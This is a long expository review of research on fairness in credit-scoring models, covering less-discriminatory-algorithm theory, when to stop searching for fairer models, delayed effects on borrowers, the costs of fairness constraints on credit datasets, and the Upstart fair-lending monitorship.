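Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when equal approval rates must cost something. They measure a model's usefulness to the lender as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR is the share of repayers it approves, FPR is the share of defaulters it approves, and λ sets how much the second kind of decision hurts. Suppose group 1 repays more often than group 2. A set of decisions with equal approval rates and at least the same usefulness exists if and only if the current model's U is no higher than

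U* = 1 − min(n₁ / n₊, λn₂ / n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of repayers and defaulters, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates.

The formula comes from imagining a lender that knows who will repay. In the three-band example, 87 people in A and 82 in B will repay, so this lender approves only them and earns 169. To equalize approval rates, it can refuse five repayers in A, which costs 5, or approve five defaulters in B, which costs 20. It chooses the first and earns 164. Any lender earning 164 or less could therefore, in principle, have equal approval rates without losing profit. The real lender earns 75, well below that limit.

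The theorem rules out one defence, that different repayment rates make every fairer alternative less profitable. It doesn't show that a lender can find a fairer alternative that is at least as profitable, because the decisions it compares include some that a lender could make only by knowing the outcomes in advance. With only the three risk bands, the best equal-approval policy earns 70, so the lender can't find one that earns 75. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating the result as a guarantee that these models are always available.

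In their second theorem, Laufer and colleagues show that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-complete, even for a lender that knows the true risk and group make-up of every type of applicant. No known method solves every case quickly, and the time required may grow enormously with the number of types. But they also show that such a lender can efficiently find a model whose gap is as close to the smallest possible as it wants. If the law counted an alternative only when it improved on the lender's model by more than some small margin, a lender that searched to within that margin would be safe. These results describe the most favourable case, because real lenders know less about their applicants.

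### When can a lender stop searching?

A lender can always train one more model, and the next might have a smaller racial gap. Hays and colleagues quote an industry blogger who complained in 2022 that nobody had proposed a limit on the search for a fairer model. They propose one with a method first posted in December 2025.

The lender first decides how much accuracy a model needs to be usable, and discards any that fall short. It then sets a threshold, γ, by dividing the cost of training one more model by the value it places on reducing the gap. It should stop when the expected improvement from one more model is no more than γ. That expected improvement is

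p × μ

where p is the chance that the next model has a smaller gap than the best so far, and μ is the average improvement if it does.

The lender doesn't know either number, so the method uses upper limits. The gap cannot fall below zero, so μ can be no larger than the smallest gap found so far. After t models, the limit on p is

1 − ((t − 1) / δ + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1))

where δ is the chance the lender will tolerate that the limit fails at any point in the search. With δ at 5%, the limit on p is about 11% after 60 models and 1% after 1,000. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, one more model should narrow it by at most 1.1 points on average after 60 models, and by 0.1 points after 1,000. A lender with a threshold of 0.1 points could stop just short of 1,000.

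These limits are cautious. Before a search begins, the chance that the 61st model will beat the first 60 is 1 in 61, or 1.6%. The limit is higher because it must also hold after an unlucky start, and when the lender looks at its results before deciding when to stop. If the lender assumes that models become rarer as their gaps get smaller, it can halve the limit on μ.

In tests by Hays and colleagues, the true benefit of training another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. With their method, a lender would generally train tens of models more than it needed, and the excess was larger on the mortgage data. The extra training was almost free, at an estimated cost of about $0.00004 per model, though a lender with larger datasets would pay more.

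The guarantee covers only repetitions of one training procedure. A lender that retrained the same model 1,000 times could prove that another attempt would hardly help, even though adding a new variable might still halve the gap. Hays and colleagues suggest that a lender use the result to redirect effort to other parts of model development. The method also assumes that measurement error does not make a new model look better than the previous best when its true gap is worse.

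### Gains that disappear on new applicants

Luck can account for much of the gain from a search. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and the measurements have a sampling error with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The best model will appear to have a gap of about 5 points, but its gap will return to 10 on new applicants. If the true gaps also varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best model would appear to improve on the average by about 7 points, and about half of that improvement would last.

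Laufer and colleagues tested this by training 100 models on one part of a dataset, choosing the one with the smallest gap between demographic groups on a second part, and measuring that model's gap on a third. On census data, where the models predicted whether income was above $50,000, the gap stayed smaller with every method they tried, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. With one type of model, usefulness rose too. On the German credit data, they found no reliable reduction. The chosen model was the fairest of the 100 on new data only about 1% of the time, the same rate as choosing at random.

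The German dataset is small, and so was its original gap. Measures that assess repayers and defaulters separately need even more data, because a small group may contain only a few dozen defaulters. *findr* (2026), which tests easily explained credit models on several datasets, suggests that this may have contributed to less stable results on the two smallest.

A gain can also disappear if the lender tested it only on applicants it had funded. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) searched for the smallest gap among nearly equally accurate models that predicted whether a consumer loan would default within five months. They evaluated the models on all applicants and on funded applicants alone, and concluded that a lender has to account for the missing outcomes of unfunded applicants when building and testing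 a model.

These problems make it hard to define a less discriminatory alternative using measurements alone. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves only the applicants who repaid in the lender's old data, but approves every applicant in its new data. If no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no racial gap in approval rates on the new data, but no lender could use it. A very flexible model can come close to this by memorizing its training data.

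They therefore propose that a court ask whether an alternative can *reasonably be projected* to be at least as accurate and have a significantly smaller gap. If a lender used a simple model because it had little data, a plaintiff should not win just by showing that a complicated neural network fits the same data better.

The choice of data for that projection matters too. Suppose a lender picked one of two models that looked identical before launch, and a year of applications then showed that the other would have had a smaller gap. Blaming the lender for its original choice seems unfair, since it had no way to know. But if the aim is to reduce future discrimination, ignoring a year of evidence makes no sense. Laufer and colleagues leave this question to the courts.

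### Lending to people who then default

The example so far has counted only the lender's profit. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) also examined how lending decisions affect borrowers' credit scores. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and being refused leaves it unchanged. Under these assumptions, a loan raises the borrower's score on average if the risk of default is below one in three.

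In the three-band example, this reverses the ranking of the two ways to equalize approvals. Rejecting 20 people from A's middle band is cheaper for the lender, but those people miss an average score gain of 41 points. Accepting 20 people from B's riskiest band raises their scores by an average of 7.5 points, although six of them default and lose 150 points each. If the default rate in that band were 40% instead of 30%, their scores would fall by an average of 15 points, so equalizing approvals this way would harm the group it was meant to help.

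Liu and colleagues applied their assumptions to 301,536 US credit scores of Black and white people from 2003. They counted a borrower as defaulting if the person fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within about two years. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, but equal opportunity and profit maximization did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered it, because the lender was so strict with white applicants that approving Black applicants at the same rate no longer meant making very risky loans.

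Equal opportunity is not always the safer constraint. Liu and colleagues prove that either constraint can lead to harmful lending, particularly when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender would then rather approve more of that group than turn away profitable customers from the larger one. Equal opportunity can also make a lender approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit.

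A lender may underestimate a group's ability to repay. Liu and colleagues show that such a lender approves too few people in the group, so a constraint that raises approvals is more likely to help. But a lender can also overestimate a group's ability to repay, as seems to have happened with Black applicants on the fintech platform that Coots and colleagues audited. A constraint that raised their approvals would have added to the error.

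Valdrighi and colleagues offer a different reply, that a borrower who repays becomes a better customer. For example, a lender might expect to break even on an applicant with a 20% risk of default. If repayment lowers the risk to 15%, a second loan has an expected profit of 0.25. The lender can refuse that loan to anyone who defaulted on the first, so the applicant has an 80% chance of getting it, and approving the first loan is worth 0.20 on average. The argument weakens quickly as risk rises. The lender loses an average of 0.50 on a first loan to an applicant with a 30% risk, and even if repayment cut that risk to 15%, the second loan would recover less than 0.18 on average.

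They simulated this with the same source of credit scores and compared two fairness constraints. One equalizes approval rates, and the other, named after the philosopher John Rawls, raises the worst-off group's approval rate without lowering anyone else's. Under the Rawlsian constraint, the lender could reduce its cut-off for Black applicants from a score of about 655 to between 620 and 550, depending on how much repayment raised scores. Any smaller reduction left either the lender or the applicants worse off in the second round without benefiting the other. When the lender equalized approval rates instead, it also turned away more white applicants, who were the majority. In that case, its second-round losses were lowest with no constraint.

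The simulation supports modest loosening near the cut-off, but it covers only one further round and compares the lender's losses in that round without counting those on the first loans. Most of its runs also assume that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, which makes approval look better for the borrower than it does under Liu and colleagues' assumptions.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that accuracy can improve because borrowers have been harmed. In one simulation, default lowered borrowers' scores but repayment did not raise them. Lending to more high-risk Black applicants therefore lowered their scores, which made it easier to correctly refuse them later. Accuracy rose, but a profit-based measure did not improve.

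Another way to avoid harm is to make borrowers' welfare the goal. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender maximize the average improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores while keeping its own loss of profit below a fixed limit. The lender would approve riskier applicants until the next loan was likely to hurt the borrower or the lost profit reached the limit. This requires a good estimate of how a loan affects people at each level of risk, and a credit score measures that effect incompletely, since someone who repays by falling behind on the rent would still gain 75 points.

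*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method for lenders that don't know how their decisions affect borrowers. It uses records of what happened after past decisions to train a model to predict well while limiting harm. The later effect can be anything measurable, such as how much a borrower saves. A lender that wanted to limit hardship would first have to collect data on it.

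## How much accuracy and profit have constraints cost on credit datasets?

Published estimates of a fairness constraint's effect on credit data range from a small gain to a loss of more than a third of a lender's profit. Few concern race, because most researchers use a few public datasets that rarely record both an applicant's race and whether the applicant repaid.

### What the datasets contain

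To measure what racial fairness costs a lender, a researcher needs applicants' financial details, their race and their repayment records. The most popular public datasets have at most two of the three.

| Dataset | Size | Outcome | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDA (US mortgages) | Over 10 million records a year | Lender's decision | Recorded, with many gaps |
| German Credit | 1,000 loans | Good or bad credit risk | Not recorded |
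| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 customers | Default the following month | Not recorded |
| Home Credit, a consumer lender in several countries | 307,511 applications | Difficulty with payments | Not recorded |
| TransUnion scores from 2003 | 301,536 people | 90 days late on a debt within about two years | Recorded |
| US fintech loans audited by Coots and colleagues | 79,251 loans | Monthly repayments | Estimated |
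| A digital lender in Southern Europe | 20,000 applications | Default within 12 months | Estimated |

None of these outcomes is affordability.

Giang Thi Thu, Doan and Le Quy (2024), in *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problem*, searched for credit datasets with more than 500 records and at least one protected attribute, such as sex or race. They chose six, including the German, Taiwan and Home Credit datasets. They list sex as a protected attribute for all six, often with age or marital status, but they don't list race for any. The closest variable to race in the German data is one for foreign workers.

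The data on the 2003 scores includes race, but only in tables of how many people in each racial group had each score and how often they defaulted. A researcher can use the tables to test different cut-offs but can't train a new model, because the score is the only input.

HMDA data is the obvious place to study race. Each 2023 record had 99 fields, according to *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026). But the public file has no credit scores, gives many debt-to-income ratios only as ranges, and shows interest rates only for loans that lenders made. Race is often missing too. Rathod and colleagues lost about a fifth of their Chicago applications when they removed those that lacked race, sex or ethnicity.

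Most lenders have reported applicants' credit scores to regulators since 2018, but the CFPB leaves the scores out of the public file because they could help someone identify an applicant. Repayment data is missing because the Act covers applications and never required lenders to report what happened to the loans. If the CFPB published the scores, researchers could explain lenders' decisions much better but still wouldn't know who repaid.

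The missing scores make racial gaps hard to interpret. In the Chicago data, lenders turned down 38.6% of Black applicants and 20.9% of white applicants, for an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.78. Rathod and colleagues sorted applicants into clusters with similar incomes, loan sizes, debt-to-income ratios and loan-to-value ratios. In one cluster, with an average income of $104,000 and a lot of home equity, lenders turned down 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of white applicants, for an AIR of 0.69. Those Black applicants may have had weaker credit histories, or lenders may have treated them worse.

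### Eight methods and an age gap

Kozodoi and colleagues ran the broadest test of profit, trying eight fairness methods on seven datasets, including the German, Taiwan and Home Credit data. The outcome was repayment. The protected group was applicants under 25, so the results are not direct evidence about race.

The paper assumes that a lender earns 26.6% of the loan amount when a borrower repays. When a borrower defaults, the lender has a 55% chance of losing nothing, a 10% chance of losing the whole loan, and otherwise loses part of it. The average loss is 27.5%, so one repaid loan almost makes up for one default. The paper also counts a 26.6% loss for every rejected applicant who would have repaid. Both assumptions make it cheap to approve more people. The same extra approvals would cost much more for a lender that needs four repaid loans to cover one default.

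Most of the methods that substantially narrowed the gap in error rates also lowered profit considerably. On average, reweighing narrowed the gap by 61% and lowered profit by 23%. Approving borderline young applicants and refusing borderline older ones narrowed it by 75% and lowered profit by 31%. A penalty during training lowered profit by only 4%, but it narrowed the gap by just 9%. The adjustment that Hardt and colleagues designed to equalize error rates performed worst, lowering profit by 60% and leaving the gap 11% wider on new applicants.

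These figures are averages over every version of each method. Kozodoi and colleagues also picked out the best combinations of profit and fairness on each dataset. Among these, a lender could bring the gap below 20 percentage points by giving up an average of 4.9% of its profit, but closing the gap completely cost more than 35%. They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level fairly cheaply, since regulation does not require perfect equality.

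Twenty points is a very loose limit, though. The gap here is the average of two differences in approval rates, one among people who repay and one among people who default. The model in the first section's example had differences of 12.5 and 5 points, so its gap is 8.75 points. It would pass this test unchanged, despite an AIR of 0.79.

The 4.9% is probably also a little optimistic. The researchers chose the best combinations by their results on the test data, so some will have scored well partly by chance, just as the fairest of 100 models usually looks fairer than it is.

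The cost also varied widely between datasets. On loans from a UK lender, the best models earned roughly 3.5 cents per euro lent when the gap was unlimited and 1.5 cents when it was eliminated. On the Home Credit data, profit fell only from about 3.9 cents to 3.7. One likely reason is that people under 25 made up 20% of the UK borrowers but only 4% of Home Credit's. A lender can treat a small group very differently without much effect on its total profit.

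### Neighbourhood income

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller loss using a much larger source of data. They used a sample of US credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021, which don't include race or individual income. They compared people in low- and moderate-income areas, where the median income is below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area or state, with people everywhere else. The outcome was falling 90 days behind on any account within two years.

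The researchers trained a boosted-tree model on two years of records, tested it on a later two years, and repeated this eight times. In the most recent training data, the model with a single cut-off for all areas approved 91% of borrowers who went on to repay in better-off areas and 85% in lower-income areas. The researchers then lowered the cut-off for lower-income areas until the two rates matched, which satisfies equal opportunity, and nobody in a better-off area lost a loan as a result.

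This lowered simulated profit by about 0.6%, assuming that one default loses as much as four repaid loans earn. The researchers say their profit measure is not in dollars and really measures how well the model performs.

Two of the paper's results seem inconsistent. Under the lower cut-off, the share of people in lower-income areas who were approved and repaid rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who were approved and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. For every 100 people, the lender would gain 9.6 from the extra repayers and lose 7.2 on the extra defaulters, so its profit should have risen. The effect is small either way, but I would not rely on the exact figure.

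About one in six of the newly approved borrowers would default, which is a cost to them as well as to the lender.

Meursault and colleagues also suggest that a lender introduce separate cut-offs along with a better model. Moving from logistic regression with one cut-off to boosted trees with two closed a gap of 7 points and still raised simulated profit by about half a percent, which could make the change easier to accept. But a lender that was going to adopt boosted trees anyway still gives up the 0.6%.

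### Sex

In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) looked for the variables behind a gap in approvals between men and women. They gave every applicant the same value for one variable, without retraining the model, and checked whether a statistical test still detected a gap.

On the German data, a decision tree failed the test but passed when every applicant was treated as having no telephone, and its AUC fell only from 0.8393 to 0.8325. Deleting a variable and retraining worked less well. Deleting the applicant's account status lowered the AUC to 0.6727, and deleting some other variables left the gap in place because the new tree used substitutes for them.

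They also calculated a cost from the model's two error rates, giving more weight to approving people who default than to refusing people who would repay. Across 12 ways of passing the test, this cost rose by an average of 11.5% to 14.5%, depending on the weight given to defaulters. But the best of the 12, which gave every applicant the same loan purpose, lowered it by 8.7%.

The fix saves money, which suggests that something was wrong with the original tree. Hurlin and colleagues had already built another tree, with slightly different settings, that passed the test and had an AUC of 0.8866. Compared with that tree, the telephone fix lowers AUC by 5 points instead of 0.7. This comparison is also shaky, because they trained and tested the models on the same 1,000 loans, which favors the more flexible tree.

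A model could also pass the test while approving women about 5 percentage points less often than men, because the groups in the German data are small (310 women and 690 men).

The Taiwan results are more reliable because the researchers tested their models on 8,575 customers whose data they had not used in training. Most models passed from the start. For one that failed, giving every customer the same value for a previous payment lowered the AUC from 0.7701 to 0.7674. Doing this with a bill amount instead lowered it to 0.7608 and raised the error cost by about 3%.

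### Race

Hardt and colleagues tested their cut-offs on the 2003 TransUnion scores, producing one of the few estimates that use both recorded race and repayment. They compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people, and assumed that lenders would break even on borrowers with an 82% chance of repaying. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

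A lender that switched from a single cut-off to demographic parity would lose about 30% of its profit, compared with 6.5% if it switched to equal opportunity. Both estimates use the same borrowers, scores and loan terms. However, the scores are more than 20 years old, and a US lender could not legally set cut-offs by race.

More recent work on race mostly uses HMDA data, so it predicts lenders' decisions. Aravinda and Bindu (2025), in *A Fairness-Aware and Bias-Resilient XAI Framework for Equitable Financial Decision-Making*, combined reweighing, adversarial debiasing and separate cut-offs for each group. They analysed race, ethnicity, sex and age one at a time. Their main result is that the AIR rose from 0.74 to 0.92 while AUC fell by at most half a point, though it is unclear from the abstract which attribute this refers to.

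The AUC could not have reflected the full loss from the constraints, because using separate cut-offs for each group does not change it. The outcome being predicted is approval, so a high AUC means only that the model still ranks applicants much as past lenders did.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* compares five types of model on HMDA data from 2021, without imposing a fairness constraint. The main groups are Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the most accurate, with a median accuracy just above 67%, but it had a gap of 24 points on the paper's equal opportunity measure. Logistic regression was nearly as accurate and had a gap of 6 points. The paper defines denial as the positive outcome, so this measure seems to compare applicants whom lenders turned down, instead of applicants who would repay.

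To estimate returns, the researchers assumed that every approved loan would have been repaid and every refused one would have defaulted. If a biased lender refused someone who would have repaid, a model that approves that person is counted as making a bad loan. The results can therefore show that some types of model copy past decisions with smaller racial gaps than others, but not what the fairer ones would cost a lender.

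*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) does measure repayment, using default within 12 months as the outcome for 20,000 applications to the Southern European lender.

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, reweighing raised the AIR of a logistic regression from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered its AUC from 0.734 to 0.723. An unconstrained neural network had an AUC of 0.792 but an AIR of only 0.58. The protected attribute was estimated from the origin of an applicant's surname and the type of area they live in, so it mixes ethnicity with social class.

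The study's other figures cast doubt on this apparently very favorable trade-off. The logistic regression approved the protected group 5.7 percentage points less often. With an AIR of 0.67, that gap implies approval rates of about 17% for the comparison group and 12% for the protected group. Since only 15.2% of borrowers defaulted, a model that refused so many people would be right at most a third of the time, yet the reported accuracy is 78.5%.

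The predicted risks have a similar problem. Their average squared error (the Brier score, where lower is better) is 0.162, which the study calls good calibration. A lender that gave every applicant the same 15.2% risk would score 0.129. Until someone explains these figures, the 1.1-point loss is weak evidence.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives changes in AUC and profit as percentages of their original values. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

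| Study and method | Protected attribute | Outcome | Change in fairness | AUC | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozodoi and colleagues, penalty in training | Age under 25 | Default | Error-rate gap 9% narrower | +0.4% | −4% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues, reweighing | Age under 25 | Default | Error-rate gap 61% narrower | −3.2% | −23% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues, best models | Age under 25 | Default | Error-rate gap below 20 points | – | −5% |
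| Kozodoi and colleagues, best models | Age under 25 | Default | No error-rate gap | – | Over −35% |
| Meursault and colleagues, separate cut-offs | Neighbourhood income | Default | Equal opportunity | None | −0.6% |
| Hurlin and colleagues, German data | Sex | Credit risk | Passes test of equal approvals | −0.8% | – |
| Hurlin and colleagues, Taiwan data | Sex | Default | Passes test of equal approvals | −0.4% | – |
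| Hardt and colleagues, separate cut-offs | Race | Default | Equal opportunity | None | −6.5% |
| Hardt and colleagues, separate cut-offs | Race | Default | Demographic parity | None | −30% |
| Aravinda and Bindu, three methods combined | Race, ethnicity, sex or age | Approval | AIR from 0.74 to 0.92 | Under −1% | – |
| *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, reweighing | Estimated ethnicity and area | Default | AIR from 0.67 to 0.85 | −1.5% | – |

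The AUC figures are roughly comparable across rows, except where one study predicts approval and another predicts default. The profit figures are less comparable because each study assumes a different loss from a default. AUC and profit also don't fall in a fixed proportion. In the tests by Kozodoi and colleagues, for example, adversarial debiasing lowered AUC by 0.2% and profit by 14%.

Rathod and colleagues divided applicants in the Chicago mortgage data into income bands, then moved the boundaries so that the racial mix of each band was closer to the overall mix. They report a "price of fairness" of 29.4%, which measures how unequal in size the bands became. This section leaves that figure out of its estimates of lost accuracy and profit because it measures neither and would be misleading.

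### Why the estimates differ so much

On the 2003 scores, requiring demographic parity reduced profit more than four times as much as requiring equal opportunity.

How far the lender goes to close the gap matters just as much, because the cost grows faster than the gap shrinks. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, so that lending breaks even at a 20% risk of default. Group B has 10 applicants at each percentage point of risk above that. If the lender accepts risks of up to 22% in group B, it approves 20 more people, whose average risk is 21%. It loses an average of 0.05 on each, or 1 in total. If it accepts risks of up to 30%, it approves 100 more people, five times as many, and their average risk is 25%. It then loses an average of 0.25 on each, or 25 in total, which is 25 times as much.

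This helps explain why Kozodoi and colleagues found a cost of 5% for a loose limit and over 35% for a strict one. A claim such as "fairness costs 5%" is therefore almost meaningless without the size of the remaining gap.

Fairness constraints appear to do little harm to accuracy or profit, or even to improve them, when the starting model is poor, as with the decision tree on the German dataset. The same happens when researchers change the model at the same time as they add the constraint.

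Small samples add noise in both directions. Kozodoi and colleagues kept 40% of each dataset for testing, which for the German data is 400 people. About 76 of them would be under 25, and perhaps 23 of those would have defaulted. Changing a single decision would move the approval rate among young defaulters by more than 4 percentage points. The German data can show how a method works, but it is too small to base lending policy on.

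Finally, the size of the protected group affects any loss reported as a share of total profit. If loans to group B bring in a tenth of a lender's profit, and the whole loss comes from those loans, a 0.6% fall in total profit is a 6% fall in the profit from group B.

### How far to trust the cheap results

This evidence supports a strong case for doubting that lenders can improve racial fairness at little cost. The recent studies that report large gains in racial fairness with almost no loss of performance measure that loss by AUC, which can barely change while profit falls by a seventh. Some of them predict approval, so they have no defaults to count. Most estimates that measure profit concern age or neighbourhood, and racial gaps in income, wealth and credit history may be larger and harder to close. The one estimate here that uses recorded race, repayment and profit does not show an especially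 low cost.

The sceptic can add that separate cut-offs understate the cost to a US lender. They are the least costly way to reach a target approval rate for each group with a given set of risk scores, because the lender always approves the safest people in each group first. A lender that can't use race when it scores applicants has to change the weights on inputs such as income or old payday loans. This also changes the scores of people in the other group, and it can rank riskier applicants ahead of safer ones within the same group.

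The law has never required a lender to close the whole gap between racial groups. A lender that starts to narrow it loses very little on the first applicants it adds, because it almost approved them anyway. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on AUC. Meursault and colleagues used a realistic loss from default and tested on later years, and their results are consistent with this.

Evidence on model multiplicity also supports the reply, since separate cut-offs lose the least accuracy or profit only when the set of scores is fixed. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* reports in a footnote that distribution matching, a training method, reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% with no loss of accuracy.

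I find the reply convincing for small improvements and unconvincing for large ones.

A lender can probably raise its adverse impact ratio (AIR) from 0.76 to 0.80 at little cost. The evidence here doesn't support the same confidence about raising it from 0.67 to 0.85, and full demographic parity could well cost a large part of the profit.

Mortgage lenders could answer much of this question themselves. They have to record applicants' race, they check credit scores before they lend, and they or the companies that collect the payments know who fell behind. A lender that joined those records could train a race-blind model with and without a fairness constraint and compare the defaults. It would still have to estimate how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

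## How much accuracy will a lender give up for a fairer model?

Lenders rarely let outsiders look for a fairer version of a model they are using. The online lender Upstart let a law firm do so from 2020 to 2024 and gave it borrowers' repayment records and estimates of their race. The firm found a model that would have approved more Black applicants but made slightly less accurate predictions. Upstart and the firm never agreed on whether the loss of accuracy was small enough to accept.

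### Why Upstart agreed to a monitor

Upstart's model predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early. Early repayment reduces the interest the investor earns. A pricing system turns these predictions into an interest rate. Banks and other investors provide the money, and Upstart earns a fee on each loan. An applicant gets no loan if their rate is above the maximum at every bank they are eligible for.

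In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people who had attended minority-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Democrats on the U.S. Senate banking committee then asked six companies, including Upstart, how they used education data. In *Upstart’s Commitment to Fair Lending*, Upstart's co-founder Paul Gu disputed the group's findings and wrote that the company's quarterly tests on millions of applicants showed that education and employment data reduced bias.

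On December 1, 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. In the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, Upstart denied all wrongdoing. Upstart paid for the monitor's work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* The monitor's statistician came from BLDS, one of the companies that sued in 2026 over the CFPB's new credit rule.

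Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by average test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority racial group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. The monitor tested the model only after these changes, so nobody outside Upstart knows how much they helped.

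### The proxy tests

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) first checked whether the model's inputs were proxies for race. The monitor trained simple models to predict each borrower's estimated race from all of Upstart's inputs and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect model scores 1.

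Random guesses weighted by each group's share of borrowers scored 0.434. The two models that used Upstart's inputs scored 0.495 and 0.480, and the monitor judged these gains too small to matter. No single input had an information value for race above 0.1, and the threshold was 0.3.

The inputs were much better at identifying age, raising the F1 for borrowers aged 62 or over from 0.062 to 0.557. The monitor therefore retrained Upstart's model on younger borrowers only and on older borrowers only, with and without the inputs that revealed age most. An input that helps only by revealing age should be useless when everyone is in the same age group. These inputs still helped, so they were not just proxies for age.

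Despite these tests, the monitor said it couldn't rule out proxies for race, because it could not see how Upstart's model combined its inputs. Upstart's Nat Hoopes went further than the monitor when the monitorship ended. He said it had confirmed that the model did not "include variables that implicate race", according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024).

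### The approval gap and the search

The monitor compared approval rates among people who applied in the first quarter of 2021 and met at least one bank's basic requirements. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants, compared with non-Hispanic white applicants, was below 0.90. It was still below 0.90 in the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, though the public reports omit the exact figures. No other group the monitor tested had a ratio below 0.90, and no gap in interest rates was large enough to trigger a search. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

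Approvals and interest rates are hard to separate on Upstart's platform, because it rejects applicants whose calculated rate is above a bank's maximum. A bank with a low maximum will tend to have a larger gap in approvals and a smaller gap in rates.

The monitor used 0.90 instead of the more familiar 0.80 partly because a lender can change an automated model and predict the results more easily than an employer can with a hiring test. The threshold also lets a lender accept a small loss for one group to achieve a large gain for another. Suppose an alternative model raises the AIR from 0.68 to 0.88 for Black applicants but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.98 for women. The 0.90 threshold allows this change, which a rule against any deterioration would block.

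To find alternatives, the monitor used an optimization program to try many subsets of Upstart's inputs. It also adjusted the training settings and retrained the model. An alternative could not create a new AIR below 0.90 for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or be much less accurate for a particular group. It also could not perform "meaningfully worse" overall, the condition that caused the dispute.

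### The monitor's standard

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) defined "meaningfully worse" by how much the existing model's measured error varied by chance:

1. Divide the borrowers' records into five equal parts. Train the model on four parts, measure its error on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test.
2. Average the five error scores. Upstart's score covers both default and early repayment, and lower is better.
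3. Calculate the standard error of that average, which estimates how far it would move if the test used different borrowers. It was 10 points.
4. Treat 10 points either side of the average as the existing model's likely range. The monitor put the chance of a result inside this range at 68%.
5. Accept an alternative as comparable if its average error falls within that range.

The monitor reasoned that Upstart had adopted its model knowing that the error might turn out 10 points higher, so Upstart must have considered that error acceptable for its business. Upstart would then struggle to argue that an alternative model with a similar error was unacceptable. A 95% range would have allowed 20 points, but the monitor chose the narrower range because it was easier to defend.

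The margin shrinks as more test results go into it, because the standard error equals the spread of the results divided by the square root of their number. A standard error of 10 points from five results implies a spread of about 22 points. Upstart used at least 15 results to compare its own models, and the same spread would give a margin of about 6 points. The monitor calculated a figure closer to 5 but thought this was probably too narrow, because repeatedly splitting the same borrowers into groups does not produce independent results.

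### Two alternatives

The monitor focused on two alternatives, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. It measured approvals on 100,000 applicants from early 2021, and loans and profit on 567,000 applicants from the same quarter.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error compared with the existing model | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
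| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Investors' annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Model 2 was within both the 10-point and 5-point margins. Model 4 would have removed every disparity the monitor considered large enough to matter, but the monitor would not have recommended it because it was outside the margin.

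Either model would have led to more loans but less total profit, lowering expected profit per loan by about 7% under Model 2 and 21% under Model 4. Upstart would have gained because it earns a fee on each loan, while its investors would have earned less. But Upstart could lose too if disappointed investors took their money elsewhere.

The figures for loans, profit and returns rest on the assumption that the existing model is correct about every borrower. The error scores and AIRs don't, because the error scores compare predictions with what borrowers paid and the AIRs only count approvals. The assumption biases the comparison against the alternative models. Suppose the existing model gives an applicant a 25% risk of default, the alternative gives 18%, and the true risk is 17%. The alternative would rightly offer a lower rate, but the calculation would record a loss.

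There is some evidence that this happened. On loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4's predictions were the closest. The investors' true losses might therefore be smaller than the table shows. However, the monitor ran this check on data the models were trained on, and none of its calculations could include the people Upstart had refused.

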